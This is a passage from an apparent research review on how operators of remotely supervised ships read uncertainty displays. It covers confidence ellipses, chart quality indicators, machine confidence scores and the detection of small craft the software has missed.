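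### How large should the ellipse be?

A designer who draws an ellipse must also choose its percentage. Brolese (2005), in *Graphic Representations of Uncertainty within Sub-Surface Environments*, gave 24 university students six displays: ellipses of 50%, 75%, 95% and 99%, a dot with no ellipse, and a table with no picture. Each student got either easy or hard scenarios. A scenario had up to six stages, and the ellipse shrank as information came in. After each stage, the students estimated the target's range and gave a minimum and a maximum. They used as many stages as they wanted before giving the order to fire.

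The six displays made little difference on most measures. When Brolese compared how often the students' limits contained the target with how wide those limits were, the 99% ellipse did best, followed by the 95% ellipse. This is an advantage for someone who needs to know how close a vessel could be. It is also unsurprising, because the edges of a large ellipse nearly mark the minimum and maximum that the student has to estimate.

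The students don't seem to have just copied the ellipse's edges, though. According to Prouty, whose account differs from Brolese's in some details, the limits that students set with the 95% ellipse contained the target only about 60% of the time. The near and far edges of a correct 95% ellipse should contain the true range almost 99% of the time, because a target can be outside the ellipse to one side and still be between those two distances. So either the students set their limits well inside the ellipse, or the ellipse was too small.

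In a later experiment by Brolese and Huf, which Prouty also describes, the 50% ellipse consistently led to more accurate decisions about proximity than the 95% ellipse, the only one Australian submarine operators had at the time. For the same data, a 95% ellipse is about twice as long and twice as wide as a 50% one. The larger ellipse may be better for judging how close a vessel could be, and the smaller one for judging how close it probably is. A watchkeeper makes both judgements, often about several vessels at once, but Brolese tested one target at a time and proposed studying overlapping ellipses later.

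### Four drawings of one boundary

The experiment closest to ordinary navigation is by Hope (2005), in *Decision-making under spatial uncertainty*. A hundred students in the geomatics department at the University of Melbourne watched an animated GPS screen on which a boat approached a restricted zone, and noted when they would turn away. The boat's position was accurate to 10 m and the zone boundary to 20 m, both with 99% confidence. Each student saw four displays, in an order that differed between groups:

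- **Limits:** dotted lines marked the outer limits of where the boundary could be, and a dotted circle did the same for the boat.
- **Scale:** the screen showed the most likely positions, and the legend stated their accuracy.
- **Probability:** the screen showed the most likely positions and the probability that the boat was already in the zone, for example 36%.
- **Graduated:** shading across the boundary darkened as the probability of being in the zone rose, with a dotted circle around the boat.

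The animation had 70 numbered slides, so a higher number means a student let the boat go further. The students then looked at still pictures and chose one of five descriptions of the boat's position, from "definitely" outside the zone to "definitely" inside it. Finally, they ranked the displays by preference.

| Display | Average slide when turning away | Answers that matched the expected one | Preference |
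|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | 25.7 | 82.7% | 1st |
| Scale | 27.9 | 74.0% | 4th |
| Graduated | 28.0 | 73.0% | 3rd |
| Probability | 30.2 | 81.1% | 2nd |

The students turned away significantly earlier with Limits than with any other display. After adjusting for display order and the students' backgrounds, Hope estimated that they typically turned at slide 24 with Limits and slide 30 with Probability, a difference of roughly 9 m. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain this difference, because the students understood the two displays about equally well.

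The results don't show which display led to better decisions. Hope set no penalty for entering the zone or for turning too early, so no turning point was right or wrong. All four displays also showed the uncertainty in some form, so there was no display without it for comparison.

The students probably understood the pictures better than their scores suggest. In one set of pictures, the boat was about 25 m inside the zone and the expected answer was "probably" inside, but 60 of the 156 answers were "definitely". Hope adds the two errors, 10 m and 20 m, to get a possible 30 m. But independent errors rarely both reach their limits in the same direction. Combining them properly gives a 99% limit of √(10² + 20²), or about 22 m, so "definitely" is a reasonable answer at 25 m.

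The Graduated display had a drawing error, which may have lowered its scores. Hope meant the area certainly inside the restricted zone to be purple, but it appeared white. Only one student pointed this out. Someone supervising several ships may be just as unlikely to notice a fault in how the screen draws uncertainty.

Users' preferences are not a safe guide to display design. Chung and Wark report that the displays users prefer do not necessarily improve their decisions. Hope's students preferred the display they understood best, but their two favourite displays led to the earliest and the latest turns. A ferry company that let its operators choose between those two could end up with quite different safety margins.

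All these participants were students, and 84 of the 100 had used mapping software for less than two years. Experienced mariners might turn away much earlier with every display. A dotted line might also influence them less, although the experiment can't show this.

### Does the edge become a wall?

In the Limits display, the boat reached the outer dotted line at about slide 24. One student told Hope that he hadn't wanted to cross the line, but was happy to go further when the boundary looked fuzzy. If the errors are normally distributed, a boat centred on the dotted line had only about a 1% chance of already being in the zone. Many students seem to have treated the line as the boundary itself, although it marked a level of probability.

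This may be useful for keeping ships out of a restricted area, as Hope suggests. It would be riskier around another vessel, because an operator may also treat the water outside an ellipse as safe. Hope's experiment showed only that people hesitate to cross a line from the outside, and didn't test whether they feel safe just outside it.

The US National Hurricane Center's forecast cone shows the probable path of a storm's centre, which stays inside the cone about two-thirds of the time. People just outside the cone can wrongly conclude that they are safe, although the centre may leave the cone and damaging winds reach far beyond the centre. A fan of possible paths drawn for a small boat has the same shape and can be misread in the same way.

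### Does an ellipse look like the object's size?

The hurricane cone gets wider because forecast errors grow with time, but a reader can easily think that the storm itself is growing. An operator could similarly think a large ellipse means a large ship. Neither the submarine experiments nor Hope's measured how big participants thought the object was, so they provide no evidence for or against this misreading.

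*Where Are You?*, a study of GPS-like displays, offers some indirect evidence. Non-experts who saw a single circle or a faded mark assumed they were at the centre of the uncertain region. So they didn't think the circle showed their size, but people already know their own size, whereas they don't know the size of an unidentified radar track. The centre is a sensible single guess when the errors are symmetrical, but it would be a bad one for a track that merges a boat with a buoy.

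The participants coped well with the harder task of combining two uncertain estimates of their location. Most used both estimates and gave more weight to the more certain one, as a sensor-fusion program does. The style of drawing didn't change their strategy, but it affected how consistently they applied it. The study concludes that non-experts understand uncertainty intuitively and that the best display depends on the task. These results are more encouraging than Hope's, though estimating a location is simpler than deciding when to turn.

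### Do people avoid whatever looks uncertain?

Hope tested this with a different task. The same students chose airport sites on maps that graded the quality of the land, with a full cylinder marking a grade as highly certain and an empty one marking it as uncertain. Students who expressed a preference chose the certain site 82.6% of the time, although Hope had balanced the pairs so that the certain and uncertain sites should have been the better choice equally often.

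Some of this is ordinary caution. Hope attached no numbers to the two levels of certainty, so a student could reasonably worry that "good, uncertain" land was really poor. That worry doesn't apply when both sites are labelled very poor, because the uncertain one can't be worse than its label and may be better. Of the 50 students given this choice, 21 picked the uncertain site, 18 picked the certain one and 11 had no preference.

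Experience didn't help, since students with more than two years' practice chose the certain site more often than the other students did. A short explanation may help more. Several students who had ranked certain poor land above uncertain poor land couldn't believe their mistake once someone explained it.

It is unclear how Hope's result applies to tracks. An airport site is something people want, and doubt made it less attractive. A boat ahead is a hazard, so doubt might make it seem less dangerous and lead the operator to ignore it. Suppose a ship can pass 0.3 miles from a confirmed anchored vessel or a mile from a dashed symbol that may be a wave. An operator who avoids anything uncertain would choose the closer pass, while one who ignores anything uncertain might steer straight over the dashed symbol. Hope's result doesn't show which mistake is more likely. It applies more directly to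 water depth, because navigators want deep water, just as people want good land.

### The quality symbol on electronic charts

Electronic charts already show how reliable their depths are. The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which sets the standards for charts, grades each surveyed area by its category zone of confidence (CATZOC). The limits on depth error grow with depth, and the table gives them for water charted at 12 m:

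| Grade | Position error | Depth error at 12 m | Full search of the seabed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 m plus 5% of depth | 0.6 m | Yes |
| A2 | 20 m | 1.2 m | Yes |
| B | 50 m | 1.2 m | No |
| C | 500 m | 2.6 m | No |
| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | No |
| U | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

If a ship needs 10 m of water and the chart shows 12 m, the real depth could be as little as 10.8 m in a grade A2 area, which is enough, but 9.4 m in a grade C area, which is not. Grades A2 and B have the same depth error and differ mainly in coverage, because surveyors have not searched all of the seabed in a grade B area and may have missed a rock. A single letter therefore combines the accuracy of the charted depths with the possibility that something is missing from the chart.

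The chart shows the grades as clusters of stars, from six for A1 down to two for D. According to Hydro International's *Improving Uncertainty Visualization in ENCs*, a 2012 study by Harper, Wells and Gunning confirmed that mariners find this display difficult to understand and rarely use it. This official uncertainty cue therefore appears to have failed in practice. The stars may be only part of the problem, because a mariner who understands them still has to work out what a grade of "C" means for the depth of water under the keel.

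A mariner who does use the grades could make the same mistake as Hope's students. Suppose one route has a charted depth of 12 m and grade A1, and another has 30 m and grade C. Allowing for depth errors, the first has at least 11.4 m of water and the second at least 26.5 m. Choosing the first route just for its better grade would give up about 15 m of depth. But a grade C area may contain an uncharted rock or wreck, so avoiding it may be rational.

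### Redesigns for the new chart standard

The IHO's newer chart standard, S-101, replaces CATZOC with an indicator called Quality of Bathymetric Data. The indicator has five quality classes, plus one for areas far offshore that are deep enough to count as safe and one for unassessed areas. In *Proposals for Visualizing Uncertainty of Bathymetric Data in S-101 ENCs*, Gladisch and Ruth (2016) designed three ways to show uncertainty on these charts.

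Gladisch and Ruth's first design covers the chart with a grid that is invisible over the best data and becomes finer and more opaque as quality falls, so the clearest parts of the chart are the most reliable. The star symbols now in use do roughly the opposite, putting the most marks on the best-surveyed water. Gladisch and Ruth rejected blur because it has no visible effect on the flat colours charts use for depth. They also ruled out a red, amber and green code, which IHO working groups wanted to reserve for under-keel clearance.

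To reduce clutter, the grid covers only a corridor along the route during planning and a circle around the ship under way. The circle's radius depends on the ship's speed and a reaction time that the mariner sets. At 20 knots and 30 minutes, the radius is 10 miles.

In the second design, the display applies the depth error so the mariner doesn't have to. An ordinary safety contour separates water that is deep enough from water that is too shallow, as if the charted depths were exact. Gladisch and Ruth would replace it with a coloured area wherever the water might be too shallow once the error is included. In the example above, the 12 m water would be coloured in a grade C area but not in a grade A2 area. This requires an estimate of the depth error at the time of passage, including tides, waves and changes in the seabed. According to Hydro International, suitable forecast models may not exist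 for many sea areas.

The third design adds a side view of the route. One line shows the charted seabed and a fainter line shows how far the real seabed could deviate from it. The display highlights in magenta any stretch where the water might be too shallow, and marks stretches that nobody has assessed.

Gladisch and Ruth based their proposals on a literature review and a list of requirements, and neither their paper nor the Hydro International article reports a trial with mariners. Hope's results suggest that such a trial should test whether the grid leads mariners to avoid deep water that is poorly surveyed, because it shows the quality of the data without relating it to the depth the ship needs. The trial should also test whether mariners treat the outlines around each quality class as limits, although they mark only where one survey ends and another begins. Mariners would probably treat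 the edge of the coloured area as a limit too, but that edge at least depends on the ship's own safety depth.

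## Do operators use, ignore or misread a machine's stated confidence?

Operators usually respond to a confidence score shown beside what they are judging, and they accept the machine's output more readily when the score is high. This doesn't always lead to better decisions. Pilots with a confidence display stalled less often in simulated icing, but students who saw confidence labels chose no more accurately than those who didn't. There is somewhat better evidence that such displays get people to pay attention at the right time.

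### What counts as using a cue well?

An operator uses a confidence cue well by relying on the machine more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. This can fail through misuse, which means accepting wrong advice (for example, turning to avoid a wave that the machine mistook for a boat), or through disuse, which means rejecting correct advice (for example, dismissing the track of a real boat).

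An operator can trust the machine more overall without using its confidence scores. Suppose a display shows 100 doubtful tracks, half with an existence probability of 0.9 and half with 0.6, and the figures are calibrated, so 75 of the tracks are boats. One operator accepts 80 tracks at random and judges 65 of the 100 correctly. Another also accepts 80, but takes all the tracks at 0.9 and only 30 of those at 0.6, and judges 71 correctly. Only the second operator uses the scores. An operator who accepts every track judges 75 correctly, because even a track at 0.6 is more likely to be a boat than not.

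Trust and good decisions therefore need separate measurements, and *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) treats them as two outcomes. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) divides trust more finely, using three conditions that Lee and See proposed in 2004: trust should match what the system can do, rise and fall as that ability changes, and be specific to each part of the system. For example, a remote operator whose trust stays the same as fog closes in fails the second condition, while one who trusts the ship's radar at night but not its daylight camera meets the third.

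### When can a score change the right decision?

Suppose software recommends one of two options. It is right 90% of the time when the screen reads "highly confident" and 60% of the time when it reads "somewhat confident". The two labels are equally common, so the software is right 75% of the time overall. These figures come from an experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). The operator also forms an opinion, and the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. When the two disagree, the best rule is to go with whichever is more accurate:

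| Operator's own accuracy | Best result without the labels | Best result with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 82.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 85% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% |

The labels help only an operator whose own accuracy is between 60% and 90%, and they add 7.5 percentage points at most. A less accurate operator should follow even the "somewhat confident" advice, and a more accurate one should overrule both kinds. (An operator who knows when his or her own opinion is shaky could gain a little more.)

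An operator looking at a boat two miles away may see an object 11 pixels long and do no better than the detector. After zooming in, the same operator may be almost certain. The detector's confidence score may not change the operator's decision in either case, but it can help the operator choose which of several tracks to zoom in on first.

### Pilots in icing

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested software that helps pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the software was overall, while the other half saw a continuously updated display of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the software's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse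 their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

This is the most encouraging result for professional operators, but the confidence score was also unusually informative. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that the advice was correct 89% of the time when confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. If high and low confidence had been equally common, a pilot who always followed the advice would have been right 57% of the time, and one who did the opposite whenever confidence was low would have been right 82% of the time. Pilots often reported disagreeing with all low-confidence advice, which worked well on average even though it meant rejecting some correct advice.

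The same rule would be dangerous for a watchkeeper. One who dismissed every track with an existence probability of 0.25 would be right three times out of four, but would ignore every real boat among them. Missing a boat is far worse than checking a track that turns out to be a wave, so counting correct decisions is a poor way to judge the rule.

The pilots could also see whether their response to the ice was working, but a remote operator who dismisses a kayak's track and passes 200 m from the kayak may never find out that it was real.

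### Students choosing between vehicles

In the experiment behind the 90% and 60% figures, 131 students each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions. For each choice, they had up to 25 seconds to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily someone could spot each vehicle. Software recommended one of the two. For 67 of the students, a label beside the recommendation read "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and the researchers explained what percentage each label stood for. After each mission, all the students learned whether they and the software had been right.

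The students who saw the confidence labels did no better than the others on any measure, including accuracy, speed and workload. But they did use the labels, because they rejected more advice, whether right or wrong, when the label was "somewhat confident". They also took longer to make correct decisions and rated the work as harder.

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice that the same person accepts. With z as the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution,

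sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the person tells good advice from bad, and a lower bias score (c) means a stronger tendency to agree. For example, a person who accepts 85% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 1.56. If a "highly confident" label raises those figures to 90% and 39%, d′ stays the same and only the bias changes. The real labels similarly made the students much more inclined to agree when confidence was high, with no reliable difference in their sensitivity.

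A change in bias can still be useful, because it makes sense to agree more often with highly confident advice. But the table above shows that the possible gain was small, and groups of about 65 students might be too small to reveal part of it. The paper also describes experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. The software showed its confidence as a rating, as odds such as 39:1 or as a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used its advice.

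The paper suggests one reason some earlier studies found a benefit from graded alarms. People in those studies had a second, simultaneous task, so they had less time to check the advice and may have relied more on the cue. A remote operator with several ships is probably closer to that situation than a student with only one decision to make. The students' task also had no equivalent of an undetected boat, because both vehicles were always in view.

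### Drivers, fog and a heartbeat

Kunze and colleagues tested whether a display can make people look up in time. In a driving simulator, 34 people searched for targets on a tablet while their automated car drove at 70 mph for 20 minutes. Fog varied visibility between about 90 m and 1 km. One group had an animated heartbeat on the dashboard, whose rate rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. At the end, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane, and seven seconds before impact the car signalled the driver to take over.

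| | With heartbeat | Without heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. The drivers with the heartbeat therefore probably gained more from what they had already seen than from reacting faster. They spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road in the 40 seconds before the takeover, when the fog was thickest, than in the 40 seconds before that. The other group's attention hardly changed. When the researchers froze the simulation halfway through, the heartbeat group also correctly answered more questions about the surrounding traffic.

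Both groups could see the fog through the windscreen, so the heartbeat mainly drew attention to something already visible. It was not a detection score and had no connection with the stopped vehicle. The equivalent on a ship would be an indicator that the cameras are working poorly in haze, applying to the whole scene instead of one track.

It is unclear which part of the display produced the effect. The dashboard screen turned red for half a second each time the heart rate rose, and that flash alone might have been enough. Everyone drove the same route with a single failure, which came when the display showed the highest uncertainty, so the experiment can't show how people would respond after many foggy hours in which nothing happened.

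Kunze and colleagues also summarise two earlier driving experiments. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers a drawing of an uncertain face when the situation was unclear, and the time to collision increased. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show the system's uncertainty. Drivers with the bars could look away from the road for longer and still took over faster than drivers without them. If that result carried over to ships, it would matter a great deal to an operator supervising several, who could look away from one to watch the others.

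### Why operators neglect some displays

The drivers with the heartbeat display took over more safely than the other group, but they reported much more effort and, even in clear air, completed fewer searches on the tablet. Before the takeover, they spent 12% of their viewing time on the display. At that rate, a remote operator with one such display for each of eight ships would spend nearly all of their viewing time on the displays.

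Few people would keep monitoring an uncertainty display through a whole watch. Kunze and colleagues expect drivers to be unwilling to make the effort over longer periods, particularly while the system is performing safely. They also cite a 2017 study by Large and colleagues in which people who monitored an uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it. Kunze's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving* (2019), makes the same criticism of displays that people have to look at directly, because someone busy with another task is likely to miss a change. Mariners rarely use the quality stars on electronic charts, and the stars have the same weakness.

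Knowing a model's overall accuracy can also weaken the effect of its individual confidence scores. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in which a percentage confidence had only a limited effect on reliance when people also knew how accurate the model had been in tests. They may have judged the model by that figure and then paid less attention to each new score. A supplier's claim that a detector is "95% accurate" could affect a ship's crew in the same way.

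People also set a machine's answer aside because they are sure of their own. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants gave an answer, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. After seeing the AI's answer, participants were right 49.8% of the time, a large improvement but far below what they could have expected from copying the AI. Explanations made them no more accurate (48.8%), although their confidence rose across the three stages. For each additional point of confidence in their own first answer, the odds that they would switch to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42%. Judging by the published statistics, there were only about 27 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. But an experienced mariner who is sure that a dark patch is just a wave could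 easily reject a conflicting detection in the same way, whatever score the display shows.

The labels changed the students' vehicle choices throughout the experiment but brought no measurable benefit. These results don't support the claim that operators ignore confidence displays. Someone who measured only overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the students had ignored the labels.

### Numbers or icons?

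One way to keep operators from ignoring a confidence cue is to build it into a symbol they already have to look at. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, tested this on a simulated radar screen. Participants decided whether each contact was hostile or friendly, using probability estimates shown as a number, a degraded or blended icon, or both.

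In Finger and Bisantz's first study, participants did well at sorting and ranking five sets of icons by how uncertain they looked. The researchers then used three of the sets to compare degraded icons with numbers, ordinary icons with numbers, and degraded icons alone. Participants performed better with degraded icons alone on some measures and equally well on the rest, so the numbers didn't help and may even have distracted them.

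All three displays showed the uncertainty in some form, so the experiment doesn't establish that showing it is better than leaving it out. The icons also showed uncertainty only about a contact's identity, so the results may not apply to tracks that could turn out to be waves.

*Displaying Uncertainty: Investigating the Effects of Display Format and Specificity* (Bisantz et al., 2005) compared more formats and found few differences in performance between them, but performance improved when the display was more specific about the degree of uncertainty. In a separate experiment, participants described what each mark meant, and their descriptions were very similar across people and formats. Together, the two papers suggest that people can read graphical marks about as well as numbers, so a designer can choose between them on other grounds, such as clutter. However, a mark with only two levels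 may discard information that operators could use.

Chung and Wark report that people performed worse in a target identification task when written confidence values accompanied a symbol for uncertainty than when they saw the symbol alone. They suggest that the extra text may have overloaded participants.

Neither Finger and Bisantz's results nor those from the drivers' heartbeat display confirm that a cue inside the symbol will influence operators without their consciously reading it, as some designers may hope. Finger and Bisantz's participants were studying the icons to identify the contacts, and eye-tracking data show that the drivers looked at their display regularly. Kunze and colleagues recommend developing displays that people can notice from the corner of the eye, which would at least make them less demanding to check.

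### A correct figure with the wrong meaning

An operator can read a percentage accurately and still misunderstand it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes difficulty in interpreting probabilities as a known obstacle to using them. People commonly confuse how often a device works with how often its message is true.

In combat identification, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a query to transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets. If no reply comes back, the target may be an enemy, or a friend whose transponder has failed. Suppose transponders fail 10% of the time and enemies never reply. A target that doesn't reply then has a 9% chance of being a friend if half of the people nearby are friends, and a 47% chance if nine in ten are. The failure rate is the same in both cases, so a soldier who knows only that rate can't tell how likely the target is to be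 a friend. Kunze and colleagues list a 2009 combat identification study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands among those in which information about uncertainty or reliability improved performance.

A ship operator who hears that a detector finds 90% of boats may think that 90% of its reports are boats, which confuses recall with precision. Labeling the displayed number with its meaning, such as "chance that this is a real object", would prevent some of this confusion.

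### When the score itself is wrong

Operators who use a confidence score sensibly will still make mistakes if the score is inaccurate. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compares well-calibrated, overconfident and underconfident AI in two experiments. When the AI's stated confidence was too low, people rejected more of its correct advice and so gained less accuracy from its help. The estimated loss from this disuse was 9.1 points on the paper's measure in the first experiment and 6.2 in the second. The direct effect of overconfident scores on accuracy was small and not significant, but it excludes any harm from people accepting more wrong advice, so overconfidence may still do harm.

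Underconfidence may be the more serious problem for small craft. If haze, or a correction based on too strict an overlap rule, has made the score for a distant kayak too low, an operator who trusts the score could reasonably dismiss the kayak.

Better training would help only partly. An operator can learn that "probable" means at least 70%, but can't tell from the screen when the sea state has changed how often "probable" detections are correct. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people have to keep adjusting their reliance as a system's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other sources. To do that, they need to learn when the system was wrong. The students learned this after every mission, but a ship's crew would have to create such feedback, for example by logging which doubtful tracks turned out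 to be boats, and the log would include only the tracks that someone checked.

Experience may make some difference. Chung and Wark report that uncertainty significantly slowed inexperienced decision-makers but didn't affect how long experienced ones took. Fast decisions aren't always good, though, and experienced operators may be quick because they no longer consider the cue.

### What researchers have tested with navigators

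Maritime researchers have mostly studied automation transparency, which covers the system's plans and reasons. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, designed three levels of it for someone supervising a ship that avoids collisions by itself:

1. The radar screen shows the ship's planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each, and whether it intends to give way.
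2. The display adds the reasons. The most dangerous vessel appears in red and another relevant one in orange, with codes for the type of vessel and encounter.
3. The display adds the input. Every target gets a marker and an initial classification, and a table lists the status of the sensors.

Sensor status is the closest these designs come to an uncertainty cue, and it appears only at the third level. None of the elements that van de Merwe and colleagues describe shows how likely it is that a target is real or correctly classified. A vessel with the code for "motor vessel" would look the same whether the software's confidence was 99% or 55%. The researchers created 70 traffic situations, which two navigators reviewed. Two navigators also reviewed the display designs. The researchers left out weather and technical failures, which are among the main reasons detections become uncertain.

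This work was preparation for a 2024 navigation experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists that experiment among several studies with expert participants, and reports that these generally supported the view that transparency improves performance. This is useful evidence for showing navigators what the ship plans to do and why, but not for showing them confidence scores, because the two can affect the same people differently. In half of their missions, the students who chose vehicles also saw how the software had reached its recommendation. This helped them accept more correct advice, decide faster and find the work easier, while the confidence labels had none of these benefits.

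Transparency made those students more inclined to agree with the software but no better at rejecting its wrong advice, even though the errors were visible in the details on the screen. A navigator who sees a neatly drawn avoidance manoeuvre might likewise accept it more readily, even when the software has misjudged one of the vessels.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) is the broadest survey of this field, covering 100 studies selected from 213 search results. It recommends clear displays of risk and proposes an interface that adapts its explanations to the operator's condition. The interface is intended to reduce mental load and make takeovers safer and more timely, but these are aims rather than measured benefits. The search terms included transparency, explainability and trust calibration,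 but not "uncertainty" or "confidence", and the review excluded research from outside the maritime field. It therefore probably missed some of the most relevant experiments, such as those with pilots and drivers, and its recommendations are no substitute for testing uncertainty cues with navigators.

Other maritime research relies on operators' reports and predictions of their errors. Lynch's doctoral thesis on MASS, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (2025), used interviews to develop principles for design and training, and a separate method to predict errors that a control centre's design might cause. Such methods can be used before the ships or their operators exist, but they can't measure how often operators overlook or misread a confidence score.

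Lynch also points out that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board and so depend more on technology. The drivers in the simulator could judge the fog for themselves through the windscreen. An operator ashore sees the fog only through the cameras it is degrading, so a stated confidence, right or wrong, could influence the operator more than it influenced the drivers.

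## Can a display help an operator notice what the autonomy has missed?

A display can probably help to some extent, but no published experiment seems to have tested this with ship operators. Every cue described so far is attached to something the software has reported. A kayak the software missed has no track, box or score, and the water around it looks the same on the screen whether the sensors searched it well or badly. A display could at least show how well the sensors searched. But experiments in other fields suggest that when a computer marks what it has found, people get worse at finding objects it missed.

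### What is silence worth?

When the system reports nothing in a sector, the operator can be more confident that the sector is empty. How much more depends on the probability of detection (P_D). Let p be the chance, before the search, that the sector contains a small craft. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a craft is there despite the silence:

p(after silence) = (1 − P_D) p / (1 − P_D p)

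Trackers use the same rule to lower a track's existence probability after an empty scan, but here it applies to water where no track has ever started.

Suppose p is 1%, so that 100 of every 10,000 such sectors contain a boat. A system with a P_D of 0.9 reports 90 of the boats and misses 10. That leaves 9,910 silent sectors, of which 10 contain a boat, or about 0.1%. A silent sector looks just as blank on the screen when P_D is 0.3, but the system then misses 70 boats, and the chance of a boat in that sector is about 0.7%, not much lower than before the search.

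| Probability of detection | Chance after silence, if 1% before | Chance after silence, if 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 5.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.70% | 7.2% |
| 0 (no working sensor) | 1.0% | 10% |

The initial chance that a boat is present matters as much as the sensor. Off a busy yacht harbour, that chance might be 10%. If a good system then detects nothing, the chance is still 1.1%, slightly higher than the 1.0% chance in emptier water with no sensor.

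A lack of detections also changes what any missed object is likely to be. Suppose a sector has a 1% chance of containing a yacht, which the system would detect 90% of the time, and a 0.2% chance of containing a kayak, which it would detect 10% of the time. Before the search, a yacht is five times as likely as a kayak. If the system detects nothing, the chances become about 0.10% for the yacht and 0.18% for the kayak. An operator checking that water should therefore look harder for a low shape close to the surface than for a sail.

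### Why a hundred frames can be worth no more than one

A camera may take several frames every second, but these are not independent searches. Treating them as independent would make even a poor detector seem reliable within seconds. For example, if a detector had an independent 30% chance of finding a kayak in each frame, it would miss the kayak in ten consecutive frames only 2.8% of the time.

But the causes of a miss usually last longer than a frame. A kayak that is too small in the image, hidden in glare or unlike anything in the training images will probably be just as hard to detect a tenth of a second later. Suppose that half of all kayaks are undetectable in the present conditions and that the detector finds the other half in 60% of frames. The average is still 30% per frame, but the detector will never find half of the kayaks, however long it searches. In the extreme case, it finds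 30% of kayaks in every frame and the rest in none. Starting from a 1% chance of a kayak, silence leaves:

| Silent frames | Frames independent | Half of kayaks undetectable | Same result in every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.50% | 0.70% |
| 100 | almost zero | 0.50% | 0.70% |

A test that reports only the share of objects detected in each frame can't show which column applies. To find out, the tester would have to follow individual kayaks and count how many the system had still not detected by a given distance.

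A later frame adds more information when something relevant has changed, for example when the ship has turned out of the glare or a wave has lifted the boat. Getting closer helps most reliably, because the boat fills more of the image, but it also leaves less time to avoid it.

### Human and electronic lookout on Danish ferries

The most direct comparison of a human lookout with software comes from ferries in the Øresund and the South Funen archipelago. In *Electronic Outlook*, Blanke, Hansen and colleagues (2019) used eye-tracking glasses to record where navigators looked while forward-facing cameras filmed the same water. A neural network trained to find buoys and ships later searched the colour images. For each object, the researchers compared when the software first detected it with when the navigator first fixated on it, meaning that the eyes rested on it for at least a tenth of a second.

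The software was on average 24 seconds earlier than the navigator (30 seconds for ships and 11 for buoys). The differences had a standard deviation of 41 seconds. If they follow the normal curve that the researchers fitted, the navigator was first for roughly 28% of the objects.

A navigator may become aware of an object before or after first fixating on it. They may already have seen it on the radar, and the glasses couldn't show which symbol on a screen they were looking at. They may also have looked at the object without recognising it. The software therefore wouldn't necessarily have given the navigator 24 seconds' more warning.

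The comparison also needs a time from both the navigator and the software, so it leaves out every object that only one of them detected. Blanke and colleagues don't say how many such objects there were, although these are what an operator most needs to know about. They do report that the software sometimes identified clouds and distant land as ships, and that the navigators watched places where there was nothing to detect yet. On the ferry *Pernille*, which crosses between Elsinore and Helsingborg, the headland at Kronborg Castle can hide approaching ships from both eye and radar. The navigator knows from experience that large, fast ships may come from behind the headland, and so watches it. In terms of Bayes' rule, the navigator assigns a high prior probability to a ship appearing there.

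The researchers tested the software separately on 111 images. It found all 47 nearby buoys and all 83 nearby ships, but it correctly identified only 27 of 82 distant buoys. For distant ships, the text gives a detection rate of about 66%, while the table lists 51 ships found and none missed. In the conference version of the study, Blanke and colleagues argue that the software detects such distant objects as the ferry approaches, in time to plan a safe path. That is plausible for buoys and ships, but the network had no other classes, so the test did not separately measure how well it detects kayaks or containers.

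The conference paper also reports that the chance of detection rises sharply once an object covers more than about 450 pixels. Since the cameras had 2,560 pixels across 55°, this gives a rough detection range for small craft. A ten-metre boat seen side-on and standing 2 m out of the water covers 450 pixels at about 500 m. A kayak and its paddler, with a visible area of perhaps 1.6 m², would have to be within about 150 m, a distance that a ship at 19 knots covers in 15 seconds.

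### Marks draw attention away from unmarked objects

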